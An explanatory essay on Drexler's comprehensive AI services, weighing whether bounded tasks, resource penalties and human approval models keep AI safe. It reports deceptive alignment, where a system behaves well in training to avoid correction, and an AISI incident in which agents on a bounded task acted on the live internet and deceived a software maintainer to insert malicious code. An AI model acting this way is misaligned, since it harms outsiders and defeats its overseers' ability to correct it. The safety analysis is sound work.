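# Comprehensive AI services: whether bounded services guided by human approval can be safe without autonomous agents

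## What are comprehensive AI services, and which dangers are they meant to avoid?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could reach and then surpass human ability at every kind of task without anyone building a single machine that does everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that a large and growing set of AI services could together provide this ability. One service translates text, another designs spacecraft, another looks for security holes, and some build new services when people want something no existing service can do. Human goals guide the work, with help from models that predict what people would approve or disapprove of.

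Drexler wrote the text between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to other AI safety researchers. They typically pictured advanced AI as an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in the world to bring about a goal. They worried about what he calls an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single system that is capable at everything, modifies itself to become more capable, and has open-ended goals about the world. He argues that people can get the benefits they expect from such an agent without building one.

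### The danger of an agent with open-ended goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of the danger in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), which defends two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or computing digits of pi forever, so we can't count on machines becoming kinder as they become more intelligent. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also compatible with the existence of moral facts, because an agent could plan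 superbly and still lack whatever other faculty it takes to grasp them.

An odd goal would matter little if the agent went about it quietly. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is the reason to expect otherwise. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. There are five on the list, and Drexler restates them all:

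- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists next year can go on working for its goal next year.
- Goal-content integrity: if someone changes the agent's goals, it will stop serving the ones it has now, which gives it a reason to prevent the change.
- Cognitive enhancement: a more intelligent agent is better at getting what it is after.
- Technological perfection: better technology widens what the agent can do.
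- Resource acquisition: so do more energy, money and material.

None of this requires malice or a desire to survive for its own sake. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked in a conversation around 1990 that turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery could be a subgoal of something as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess. People who might switch the machine off, correct its goals or want the resources for themselves would then be in its way.

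Bostrom's argument that an agent will seek to preserve itself applies only if its final goal extends some way into the future. He also describes circumstances in which an agent would rewrite its own goals, for instance to make a promise credible to partners who can inspect them. Drexler finds reassurance in the orthogonality thesis, usually cited as a reason for alarm, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If that is true, a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that it finishes the same day, and gathering power for such a goal would waste time. This reassurance depends on the task's objective ending at a set point and giving no credit for effects beyond its scope.

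### Tool AI in 2012

The idea of building intelligence without an agent is older than CAIS. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it central to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his critique of a charity concerned with the risks of AGI. His example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change a setting and look at another. The program is not built to maximise any quantity in the world, so deceiving the user would serve no purpose.

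Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool reports A in a form the user can follow, along with the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. He thought programmers could nearly always separate calculating an action from carrying it out, and could then leave out the second step. He distinguished his tool, which was supposed to have no wishes, from an "oracle", a question-answering AI, because the discussions of oracles that he had seen described either an unfriendly agent locked in a box or an agent carefully designed to want to be helpful.

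He answered three objections. The first was that AGI will come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that such a program must be an agent. He replied that people could run a tool through a process of self-improvement that stops after a set number of rounds and yields a new tool. The second was that a tool may lack data it needs. He replied that the tool can explain what it lacks and why, and people can decide whether to collect it. The third was that people will build agents anyway, to outrun their rivals. He replied that such people would be ignoring ordinary caution and would ignore any theory of safe agents too, so security measures are needed to stop them. That may be right, but it doesn't explain how to stop them, and CAIS faces the same difficulty.

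Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, replied that Karnofsky had described a kind of oracle after all, one that makes plans and does not modify itself. The institute held that tool AI has its own safety problems. For example, a large plan has more consequences than a person could read through, so the program has to select which ones to report, and a poor selection can leave out the one that matters without any intent to deceive. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the main target of Drexler's report, considered both oracles and tools as possible forms of an advanced system.

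Drexler shares Karnofsky's starting point but limits AI systems differently. A tool is supposed to be safe because it only displays its answer. A service may act, and Drexler often uses the example of driving a car. Its safety is supposed to come from limits on the task's scope, duration and resources. Drexler also says much more than Karnofsky about how a world of limited systems could reach general ability.

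### Services that develop services

Drexler defines a service as a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. The definition covers what a system does and leaves open how. An engineer using it starts with a behaviour somebody wants and asks what could produce it, whereas much writing on AI safety started with a powerful machine and asked how it would behave. Programmers have organised large software as services for decades, with big services calling on smaller ones and some services only coordinating others.

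So far this covers only a fixed list of tasks, and general intelligence means being able to take on tasks that nobody has listed. The model includes such tasks by treating the development of new services as another service. Drexler argues that developing a capability means building a system that has it, and that the builder need not change in the process. Suppose a hospital wants software for a job that no existing system does. One service interprets the request and asks the staff to clarify it. Others propose designs, build a candidate and test it, and still others monitor it on the wards and gather complaints for the next version. If such services can handle any request, the whole set has general intelligence even though no single service does. Drexler uses the "C" in CAIS to mean the same range of abilities as the "G" in AGI, so it is true only by definition that an AGI agent could do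 nothing that CAIS could not. The remaining questions are whether such a set of services is feasible and what it would cost, and he accepts that a critic may reject the model as infeasible.

The model also separates developing a system from using it. People learn and work with the same brain, and Drexler thinks this has misled them about machines. He asks the reader to imagine a scientist whom a drug has left unable to form long-term memories. She could still solve hard problems, and nobody would call her unintelligent. AI developers routinely train a system, then release a version that stays fixed until they replace it. Self-driving cars show why they might continue to do so. If a million cars send their experience to one development centre, it gathers experience a million times as fast as a single car could, so a car that learned only from its own trips would fall behind. The centre can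 also test each new version before any car runs it.

A stable product with one purpose is attractive for safety because developers can test it at length before anyone relies on it. Tests on a system that keeps rewriting itself may be out of date within days. But developers don't have to separate learning from action. Drexler grants that they can combine the two in a single system, and he argues that they won't because keeping them apart has practical advantages.

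The same reasoning shapes his account of runaway progress. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1966 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers mostly placed this loop inside one agent that improves itself. Drexler puts it in the research process as a whole, by a short argument:

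1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, a piece at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate those parts as well.

He could point to early cases from 2017, in which researchers had used machine learning to search for better network architectures and training algorithms, though people still had to define what the search covered. If this trend reached its limit, AI systems would do all the research that produces better AI systems. Each improvement would then help produce the next, without any single agent improving itself.

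The argument would work just as well if one enormous agent did all the automating. To show that automated research would be distributed, Drexler needs the further premise that AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing chips, training methods and benchmarks, none of which requires competence at everything. He also points out that in the usual takeover story, a system becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good enough at modelling the world and making plans to seize control of it. Developers would therefore have the first ability before the second existed, and could use it to speed up ordinary research. The transition need not be slow, and Drexler expects that AI capabilities may advance surprisingly fast, and that crime, military instability and economic disruption may arrive sooner than people think.

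### Translation: wide knowledge, narrow task

Drexler argues that a service can be meaningfully narrow even if it needs broad knowledge of the world to be useful. His example is machine translation. To translate any text as well as the best human translators, a system would need knowledge of chemistry, sport, history, law and the motives of characters in novels, and its developers have a strong incentive to give it more of this knowledge. Drexler had Google's systems in mind. Google's engineers trained one on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and they built a single model with 278 million parameters that translated twelve language pairs nearly as well as the best models built for one pair. That model's internal representations of sentences with the same meaning were similar across languages, which suggests that it had learned to represent meaning and not just vocabulary.

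But the task itself is small. In programmers' notation, the translator is a function of type string → string, which takes in a text, returns a text and then stops. Its success doesn't depend on any later state of the world. If developers score the system on both the quality of its output and the computing it uses, optimising it harder concentrates the computing on translation and leaves none for other projects. The job of developing a translator is bounded too, since it ends with a finished translator. The training data, the scoring and the limits on resources together define the task, so nobody has to write a formal definition of translation.

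The translation example shows that broad knowledge and a narrow task can coexist. It is weaker evidence that most useful work is like translation, where examples of good results are plentiful and a job ends with its last sentence. Drexler leaves open how many kinds of task are like this. He expects broad knowledge to be harmless in itself when a service applies it to driving cars or engineering a city's transport, but says the risks would be enormous if an autonomous corporation applied the same understanding to a different objective, unconstrained profit.

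### Agents as products

CAIS does not exclude agents. A self-driving car is an agent, and Drexler counts stable, task-focused agents, some of them perhaps superintelligent, among the things that services will build and supply. He denies that anyone needs an AGI agent to drive AI progress or to provide general ability. Companies and armies compete to achieve particular results, such as driving a route, proving a theorem or disarming an opponent. No single result requires every competence at once, and a service that develops new services can handle new kinds of results. An AGI agent would have to combine all these competences, including the ability to develop new ones, in one autonomous, self-modifying system. That would make it harder to build and harder to align with human goals, and Drexler sees no gain in usefulness to justify the added difficulty.

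Drexler acknowledges that services that can build anything can build an AGI agent, so CAIS lowers the barrier to making one. Many people want to do so, and he thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it. He writes that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents". He hopes that superintelligent services for advice and security will already be in place when the first AGI agent appears, so that the world can contain it. But those services would have to come first, and a builder in a hurry might not wait for them.

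Drexler presents CAIS as both a forecast and a recommendation. He argues that AI already advances through increasingly automated research and reaches people as services that translate, steer cars or recognise faces, and that this pattern can scale all the way to superintelligence. He advises developers to keep to the pattern on purpose, because he thinks this helps safety without slowing anyone down. People follow safety advice more readily when they give up nothing by doing so, so the advice would be weaker if the forecast were wrong. If agents turned out to be worth much more than services, developers might still be wise to choose services, but they would be giving something up, and somebody would have to persuade or compel them.

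Drexler's case therefore depends on five claims, any one of which could fail while the others held:

- A single service is safe. A system with a bounded task has no reason to seek power, however intelligent it is.
- Models that predict human approval and disapproval guide services well, even when other systems optimise hard for a good score from them.
- People keep control. Those who set the goals and choose among proposals understand enough for the choice to be really theirs.
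- The collection stays safe. Services that are harmless one at a time do not add up to an agent, or cooperate to defeat the checks that they were supposed to provide on one another.
- Services can compete. A developer who keeps to them does not lose to one who builds an autonomous agent, though the essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that the agent would win.

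## Does giving an AI system a bounded task keep it from seeking power?

Drexler's case begins with the claim that a bounded task gives a system no reason to seek power. Drexler argues for it in pieces across several short chapters. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. An agent has reason to seek power only if its goals concern the future, and reach far enough into it for the power to be of use.
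2. Practical tasks end, or people can arrange them as a series of tasks that end.
3. If developers charge a system for the resources it uses, optimising it removes planning that does not help with the task.
4. A system can satisfy the axioms of rational choice, and draw on any amount of intelligence, without pursuing anything in the world.

If all four hold, developers can make a service as intelligent as they like without giving it a reason to seek power. Drexler claims only that this is possible, not that every system people use for a limited job will behave well. He writes that keeping to the services model "by no means guarantees benign behaviors".

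### Tasks that end

The premise about goals comes from Bostrom, who lists intermediate aims that help with many final goals but not all. For example, an AI translator's goal is only to translate the text it is given, and more intelligence would improve that translation without extending the goal to other texts.

The claim that practical tasks end is more ambitious. Drexler supports it by sketching the work that a world of services would involve: asking clients what they want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying them with resources, monitoring the quality of results and upgrading whatever falls short. He argues that each of these jobs is bounded because clients want it done without undue cost or delay, and he finds it hard to name a bounded human goal that another arrangement would serve more readily. But his sketch doesn't rule out the possibility that dividing work into bounded tasks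 leaves something undone. Monitoring quality, for instance, never ends. People can divide it into daily reports, but a system that starts afresh each morning will miss a fault that builds up over months unless something else keeps a record.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) accepted that training can make many services bounded and "myopic", meaning concerned only with the current episode. He doubted that this would work for an overseer, a service that allocates other services on a large scale. An overseer would need superhuman planning and wide knowledge of the world, and probably "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo guessed that Drexler would break the overseer itself into bounded services. Whether that works depends on how well large plans can be divided into bounded tasks.

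The end point has to limit which effects the objective counts, as well as how long the system runs. Suppose a service writes a sales letter in five minutes, and its developers score it a month later by whether the customer signed. Anything that moves the customer towards signing during that month counts in the service's favour. Drexler's condition that remote and long-term effects contribute no value rules this out, but developers who want sales may be tempted to break it.

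### When extra resources pay

The length of a task matters because acquiring resources takes effort, and a short task may not leave enough time for them to save more effort than they took to acquire. Suppose acquiring extra computing takes effort *c* and then saves effort *g* for every hour of use. If the task has *T* hours left, acquiring the computing is worthwhile only if *gT* is greater than *c*.

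Suppose a system must work for one hour to acquire a second machine (*c* = 1), which then saves half an hour of every remaining hour of work (*g* = 0.5). On a five-minute translation, the machine would save two and a half minutes but take sixty to acquire. Even a better machine could save at most five minutes. On a research task with 72 hours of work left, the original machine would save 36 hours and still take only one to acquire. Acquiring it breaks even when the remaining work is *c*/*g*, or two hours.

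Both tasks are bounded, and in neither does the system value computing power for its own sake. They differ only in the time remaining. The time it takes to acquire the machine also matters. If the translator could take over an idle machine in one minute, the break-even point would fall to two minutes, and taking the machine would save time even on the short job. A more capable system may find easier ways to acquire resources, so greater intelligence can make acquiring them worthwhile even when the goal is unchanged.

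Interruption works differently from resources, because staying on has some value to a system in even the shortest task. If somebody switches off a translation system after four minutes, it gets no credit for half a text. But a system can do little to prevent a shutdown in one minute, and a program that only turns text into text may have no way to affect the switch.

In an online discussion of his post, Ngo raised the problem of resources with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. Shah had argued that a service could be approximately rational as long as its utility function, which measures how good each outcome is for it, was bounded. Ngo asked what would happen if a service realised that it could seize many more resources to fulfil this bounded function. Declining would be irrational by the service's own measure, but going ahead seemed rather unsafe. Shah answered that it would go ahead.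 He explained that he meant a bound on time, not on the function's maximum value, and he hoped that a service would have no way to seize a great many resources and use them productively within that time.

A limit on value would give much weaker protection. A system that can earn at most one point, for a correct proof, can still run another check to raise the probability that the proof is correct from 99% to 99.9%, and then another, so more computing always raises its expected score. A deadline ends the checking, but a deadline three days away leaves time for a lot of it, and people now give AI systems much longer tasks than they did when Shah and Ngo had this exchange.

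### Charging for resources

For longer tasks, Drexler answers that developers can write a penalty for resource use into the objective. In the research example, suppose they add a 40-hour penalty for using any machine outside the system's allotment. Acquiring the second machine now counts as 41 hours lost and 36 saved, so the system has no reason to do it. Developers can set the penalty at whatever level gives them the system they want, even if it doesn't match the market price of computing.

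Writers on AI safety often treat strong optimisation as a source of danger, because a powerful search may find strange and harmful ways of achieving a goal. Drexler replies that they are thinking of open-ended goals with weak limits on resources, and that when an objective is bounded and penalises resource use, stronger optimisation leaves less capacity for anything outside the task. He compares such a system to a racing car, which cannot carry passengers because it is designed entirely for speed. Planning also uses computing resources, so a thoroughly optimised component would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He would also penalise unintended effects that matter to people.

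The charge stops the system from seeking power that has nothing to do with the task, since that would be waste. Power that helps with the task is harder to prevent. In the research example, the second machine speeds up the work that the developers asked for, so only the size of the charge keeps the system from taking it. The charge also discourages only what somebody measures. If the system finds a machine that nobody meters, only one of the 41 hours counts against using it. A high charge would also discourage the system from using a second machine that its developers would gladly have lent it, and the job would then take about a day and a half longer.

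### Rational choice without a goal in the world

Another argument for expecting dangerous agents comes from decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices among gambles satisfy a few axioms, such as having no circular preferences, it chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Choices that violate the axioms look like mistakes, so it can seem that any sufficiently advanced system must become a utility maximiser, and so something like an AGI agent.

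Drexler points out that the axioms are easy to satisfy. A system satisfies them if it never acts, if it values all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once, because inconsistency requires at least two choices. The theorem guarantees that some utility function fits the system's choices, but it places no limits on what that function values. Shah similarly said in the discussion with Ngo that all behaviour maximises some expected utility, so calling a system an expected utility maximiser, taken literally, rules out no behaviour.

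Drexler's most important case is a predictor that works as a fixed function. It might take a present state and return a future one, or take an outcome and forecast whether people would approve of it. More knowledge and better reasoning improve its answers. Each answer may be useful to somebody, but giving an answer cannot violate the axioms, and nothing in the function refers to events after the answer. Such predictors can still help guide actions. For example, a car could use a superintelligent model to predict how people would react to each way of steering, and its task would still end when it reached the address its passenger chose.

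This shows that power-seeking doesn't follow from rationality, but it doesn't show that a given trained system resembles the harmless examples. Reinforcement learning is a reason to doubt that it does. Developers train a system by giving it a numerical reward for good results, and people often describe the trained system as an agent that seeks reward. Drexler thinks this description confuses the trained system with the training algorithm. The algorithm uses the reward to adjust the system, and the finished system may run without any reward. He cites work at DeepMind in which researchers trained agents to play many Atari games. The scores from different games had no common scale, so the researchers had to keep adjusting them to produce useful training signals, whereas a utility function would have needed a single scale throughout.

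He doesn't think this makes reinforcement learning safe. He describes a system with full access to the internet whose objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall and then crash a power grid to bring the price down. This objective never ends, so the example doesn't count against the argument about bounded tasks. But the separation between reward and goal is also a difficulty for Drexler, because if a trained system does not pursue its reward, a bounded reward does not guarantee a bounded goal.

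### Goals that training did not specify

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examine what a trained system might pursue instead. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches for a network that does well on the developers' objective. If the resulting network is also an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser. Its own objective need only have produced good results during training.

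A maze example illustrates the gap between the objective developers reward and the one a system learns. Developers reward a system for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. A system that has learned to reach doors and one that has learned to reach red things will get identical scores in training. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the second system may skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door. In another example, a cleaning robot has learned to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

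A system can learn the wrong end point for its task in the same way. If a translator has only ever worked on one text at a time, its training scores would be the same whether its learned objective was to translate the present text successfully or to have texts in general translated successfully, because nothing it did in training could affect any other text. Drexler's penalty for computing would apply to any planning about other texts, but not to an objective that had not yet led to such planning.

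Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless give Drexler some support, through a simple model of when training would produce a mesa-optimiser. Suppose a task comes in *N* varieties, each of which needs a different policy. Training has *P* bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the set of candidates. It costs *f*(*x*) bits to build a system that can do *x* bits of searching for itself when it runs, and whatever remains has to be spread over all the varieties. The total optimisation that each variety receives is then

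(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

One more bit of internal search is worth adding if it takes fewer than *N* extra bits to build. Training does better to perfect a few fixed policies when *N* is small, and to build a system that works out what to do in each case when *N* is enormous. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that restricting tasks might make mesa-optimisers less likely, and name Drexler's collection of services as a way to do that while staying competitive.

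A task with a narrow output can still have widely varied inputs. Drexler's translator only returns text, but it must handle texts on any subject. It must also understand people's motives, and Hubinger and colleagues suspect that modelling people makes mesa-optimisation more likely. People often choose means to ends, so a system that can reason about them has machinery it could reuse to do its own optimising. For both reasons, Drexler's favourite example of a safe service is less reassuring than its short run time suggests.

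Their analysis also complicates the plan to penalise resource use. Penalising running time should discourage internal search, since searching takes time. But if a mesa-optimiser arises anyway, the same penalty may favour one that pursues a crude stand-in for the real objective, because a stand-in takes less time to work out. Penalising the length of the system's description would probably encourage internal search, since a general search procedure can be a very compact way to store a complicated policy. A developer who followed Drexler's advice would therefore have to choose carefully which resources to penalise.

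The most dangerous case in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to avoid correction. In a small example, a system moves around a grid. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its learned objective is to reach corner B. It runs five times, and the developers can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B straight away, they correct it and it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times.

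Deceiving the developers helps the system here only because its learned objective counts all five runs. If the objective covered only the current run, the system would go directly to B, and the developers would see the fault and fix it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore say that deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends across changes to the system. They do not know when training would favour such an objective, but think it most plausible where success requires planning across episodes. Short, separate tasks do not encourage this, which supports Drexler's case, but Ngo's overseer might need to plan across episodes.

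All of this was theory, and Hubinger and colleagues said that the systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Later experiments tested how training on a narrow task affects a system's behaviour on other tasks. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the original study, Betley and colleagues (2025) took finished language models and trained them a little further, or fine-tuned them, on answers containing insecure code. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect was largest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented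 as educational.

The training set consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers reproduced the result, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in several other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car repair, using 6,000 generated questions for each. Bad advice in any one field made the model misaligned beyond that field, and to a greater degree than the insecure code had. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. This matters for anyone who trains a service on real records, because checkers are most likely to miss subtle errors.

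Researchers measure the effect by asking the fine-tuned model open-ended questions and having another model judge the answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used 56 questions, generated 1,000 answers to each, and counted an answer as misaligned if the judge scored its alignment below 30. Its training examples included advice to invest emergency savings in volatile assets.

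Narrowly fine-tuned models can give misaligned answers at substantial rates when prompts fall outside the field of their training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three of these models on 168 such prompts, collecting eight answers to each prompt from each model. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the sports model 27.3% and the financial model 34.5%.

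But the effect is also easy to weaken. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two small models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports, producing six models. Half of each training set was ordinary chat. Five of the six models showed negligible misalignment outside their field. The exception, Qwen3-8B trained on financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 points).

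These experiments weaken the inference that a system trained on a bounded task will itself be bounded. Every training example was about one subject, but the models' behaviour changed on others. The experiments do not show that training a service to do good work makes it dangerous, since training on secure code had no such effect. They also do not show power-seeking, because a model can write that it would like to take over the world without having formed a plan to do so. The models were also far from Drexler's ideal. He expected abilities remote from a system's task to be "reliably absent", because cost-sensitive optimisation would have removed them. The researchers began with general models, and the fine-tuning left their other abilities in place. A service that a company makes by fine-tuning a general model would also start with abilities remote from its task.

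### A limited task on the open internet

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* on systems that took harmful actions while working on a limited task. The task was to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on two versions of the network, with 122 runs in total. In 10 of them an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

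Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed within bounds in all their runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

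The challenge had a definite solution and did not call for influence over outsiders. AISI says the agents did these things to complete the task, and that nobody had instructed them to deceive. The thesis of instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour, which occurred here on a small scale and in pursuit of a bounded goal. The earlier calculation shows how that can happen. The agents had time, the task was hard, and trying something on the open internet had little downside for them.

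The test conditions limit how far the result generalises. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, though agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, though agents seeking power for its own sake might have done so.

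A defender of Drexler can reply that none of these systems was the kind of service he proposed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* described them as models connected to tools and designed to act over many steps on their own. They were general agents given a narrow task. A Drexler-style service for the same job would have had access only to the simulated network and its tools, and would have been penalized for any effect outside that network. Drexler had already warned against combining reinforcement learning with open access to the internet in his example of the money-making system.

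The reply is fair, and it changes what the argument claims. If the missing safeguards were limits on access, the safety comes mostly from those limits and much less from the task having an end. Limits on access would also help contain a system with an open-ended goal, and somebody has to impose and maintain them. AISI now plans tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and it advises evaluators to assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit.

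Some useful work can't be cut off from the world in this way. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it. A service that negotiates a contract or traces a fault through several companies' systems has to deal with outsiders to do its job. Its developers can't forbid every outside effect, so they have to penalize it for the ones that people would object to, but nobody can list those in advance. Drexler proposes predicting them with models trained on what people approve and disapprove of.

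## How would human goals and predicted disapproval guide a service?

In Drexler's model, people's goals guide other services as they design and build the service those people requested, rather than being given to a finished superintelligence. Predictions of approval and disapproval help with the many things people never think to mention.

### From a request to a working service

Suppose a hospital manager asks for software to reduce the number of appointment slots wasted when patients don't turn up. The process Drexler describes for engineering design also fits this request. A conversational service turns the manager's words, along with any sketches or references to earlier systems, into an informal description of what she wants. It might ask whether a slot counts as wasted if the patient cancels that morning, and whether the software may contact patients directly. Another service translates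 the description into a technical specification and asks her about anything unclear. Drexler assumes such services will understand ordinary language well. Where they don't, they can consult large bodies of text or ask more people.

The specification limits the task's purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. The clinic's software might be allowed to send messages and change bookings but not to access medical records. It might also have a fixed budget and be barred from lengthening waits in other departments. No plan may break a hard limit, but the service weighs soft limits against a plan's benefits.

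Design services then propose candidates, simulate them and score them against the objectives and limits, including limits that nobody stated. They keep good designs in a shared library for later requests. Other AI systems look for flaws and perverse plans, and the designs that survive this screening compete with one another before anyone installs one. Once a design is running, monitoring services watch for failures and unexpected behaviour. As with the self-driving cars, developers can pool reports from every user to improve the next version.

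Drexler thinks consulting the manager adds value rather than slowing the work, because finding out what people want is part of designing anything. He concedes that a system can give people exactly what they think they want and still do harm. Another problem is that no one can write down every limit the software should respect. The manager would never think to forbid it from telling patients that they will die if they stay at home, though such messages might fill a lot of slots.

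### The approval model

Drexler proposes guiding services with an approval model, which predicts whether people would approve or disapprove of a described action, plan or outcome. He credits the idea to computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that nearly everything people have written is about what someone did and what others thought of it.

The proposed training data are therefore very broad, including news, history, fiction, sitcoms, social media, legal codes, court records, moral philosophy and footage from security cameras. In an advice column, for example, a reader describes what he did to his sister and the columnist gives her opinion of it. Ordinary records contain few cases of the strange plans that an advanced system might produce, so Drexler would also invite the public to "fool the AI". Participants would invent difficult cases, and developers would add to the training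 data any case where the model mispredicted people's reactions.

These sources record what people said, which may differ from what they thought. A court may acquit a man whose conduct everybody involved found disgraceful, and old books include praise for things that most readers now abhor. A useful model would also have to learn these differences.

Drexler thinks developers can build approval models without the risks of agents. He expects machine learning to be good enough for this before advanced agents arrive, and he argues that the model, like his other predictors, only returns a forecast. But Hubinger and colleagues' worry about systems that model people applies especially to approval models, since they do little else. A system that acts on the forecasts may also cause harm, even if the predictor itself is harmless.

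How good the model has to be depends on the service. Drexler expects the criteria for approval to be fairly simple for self-driving cars and perhaps intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

### Four uses of one forecast

A service can use the same forecast in several ways, which can lead to different decisions. Suppose the clinic's software compares three plans, using the invented figures below. "Approval" is the predicted share of hospital managers who would accept the plan, and "concern" is the predicted share who would think it important enough to want a say.

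| Plan | Slots saved per month | Approval | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text every patient a reminder | 50 | 95% | 10% |
| Double-book patients who seem unlikely to come | 110 | 60% | 80% |
| Strike off patients who have missed two appointments | 130 | 15% | 90% |

With no approval model, the software would strike patients off, since that saves the most slots.

When used as a constraint, the model rules out plans that people would probably reject. With a cut-off of 30% approval, the software can no longer strike patients off. It double-books instead because, of the remaining plans, that one saves the most slots.

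The software can also use the forecast to decide when to ask a person. Drexler suggests that a model may predict what people care about more reliably than it predicts their verdict. For example, it can easily guess that a manager will care about double-booking, but not what she will decide. So the software could ask whenever predicted concern is high (say, above 50%) and approval is uncertain (say, between 30% and 70%). It would then ask the manager about double-booking but not about the other two plans, because hardly anyone minds a reminder and the model is fairly sure that she would refuse to strike patients off.

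The 60% is a prior, a starting estimate of what this particular manager wants, and the software revises it after hearing what she says. With a good prior, the software can infer a lot from a few words. Suppose she mentions that the waiting room is already overcrowded, and that managers who would refuse double-booking are four times as likely to mention this as managers who would accept it. The odds that she would accept fall from 60:40 to 60:160, or about 27%, so the software proposes reminders. If she had complained instead that patients wait months for a slot, the odds might have risen.

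Finally, the software could make predicted approval its target and choose the plan that scores highest. It would send reminders, which score 95% but save the fewest slots. If it can also invent plans, it will search for one that scores even higher, whether or not people would actually like it. Developers already use reward models trained on human judgements as targets in this way.

Drexler writes mostly about using predicted human approval as a prior, as a constraint, or to prompt requests for advice. In design work, he would use predicted approval to include standard features by default and predicted disapproval to drop options whose foreseeable side effects are too bad. Forecasting errors have limited consequences in these roles. If the model wrongly rejects a plan, the clinic loses a good idea, and if it wrongly accepts one, the plan must still do well on the task and stay within the other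 limits. If the system instead chose plans to maximize predicted approval, no other requirement would limit the effect of an error.

### Harm that nobody foresees

An approval model judges events described to it but doesn't predict which events will follow from a plan. Drexler himself makes this distinction, and says such models can work well on the intended consequences of an agent's actions while missing the unintended ones.

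A model trained to predict human disapproval should be good at catching obviously objectionable plans. Drexler discusses an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people for its experiments. The kidnapping is a step in the plan, so anyone who reads the plan can object to it, and the model should predict that objection. The same reasoning applies to many of the stories in which a machine achieves its goal by monstrous means.

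The reminder texts are a harder case, even though 95% of managers would approve of them. Suppose some patients share a phone with a relative, who learns from a message that they attend a clinic for sexually transmitted infections. If the description given to the approval model includes this, predicted approval will fall sharply. But if no part of the system has foreseen it, the model will still return 95%, which is accurate for the harmless message described to it but not for the message's actual effects.

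A better approval model cannot make up for harmful side effects that the forecasting services miss. Suppose these services predict 70% of a design's harmful side effects, and the approval model flags 98% of those predicted. Together they catch about 69%. A perfect approval model would raise that only to 70%, while improving the forecasters to 90% would raise it to about 88%.

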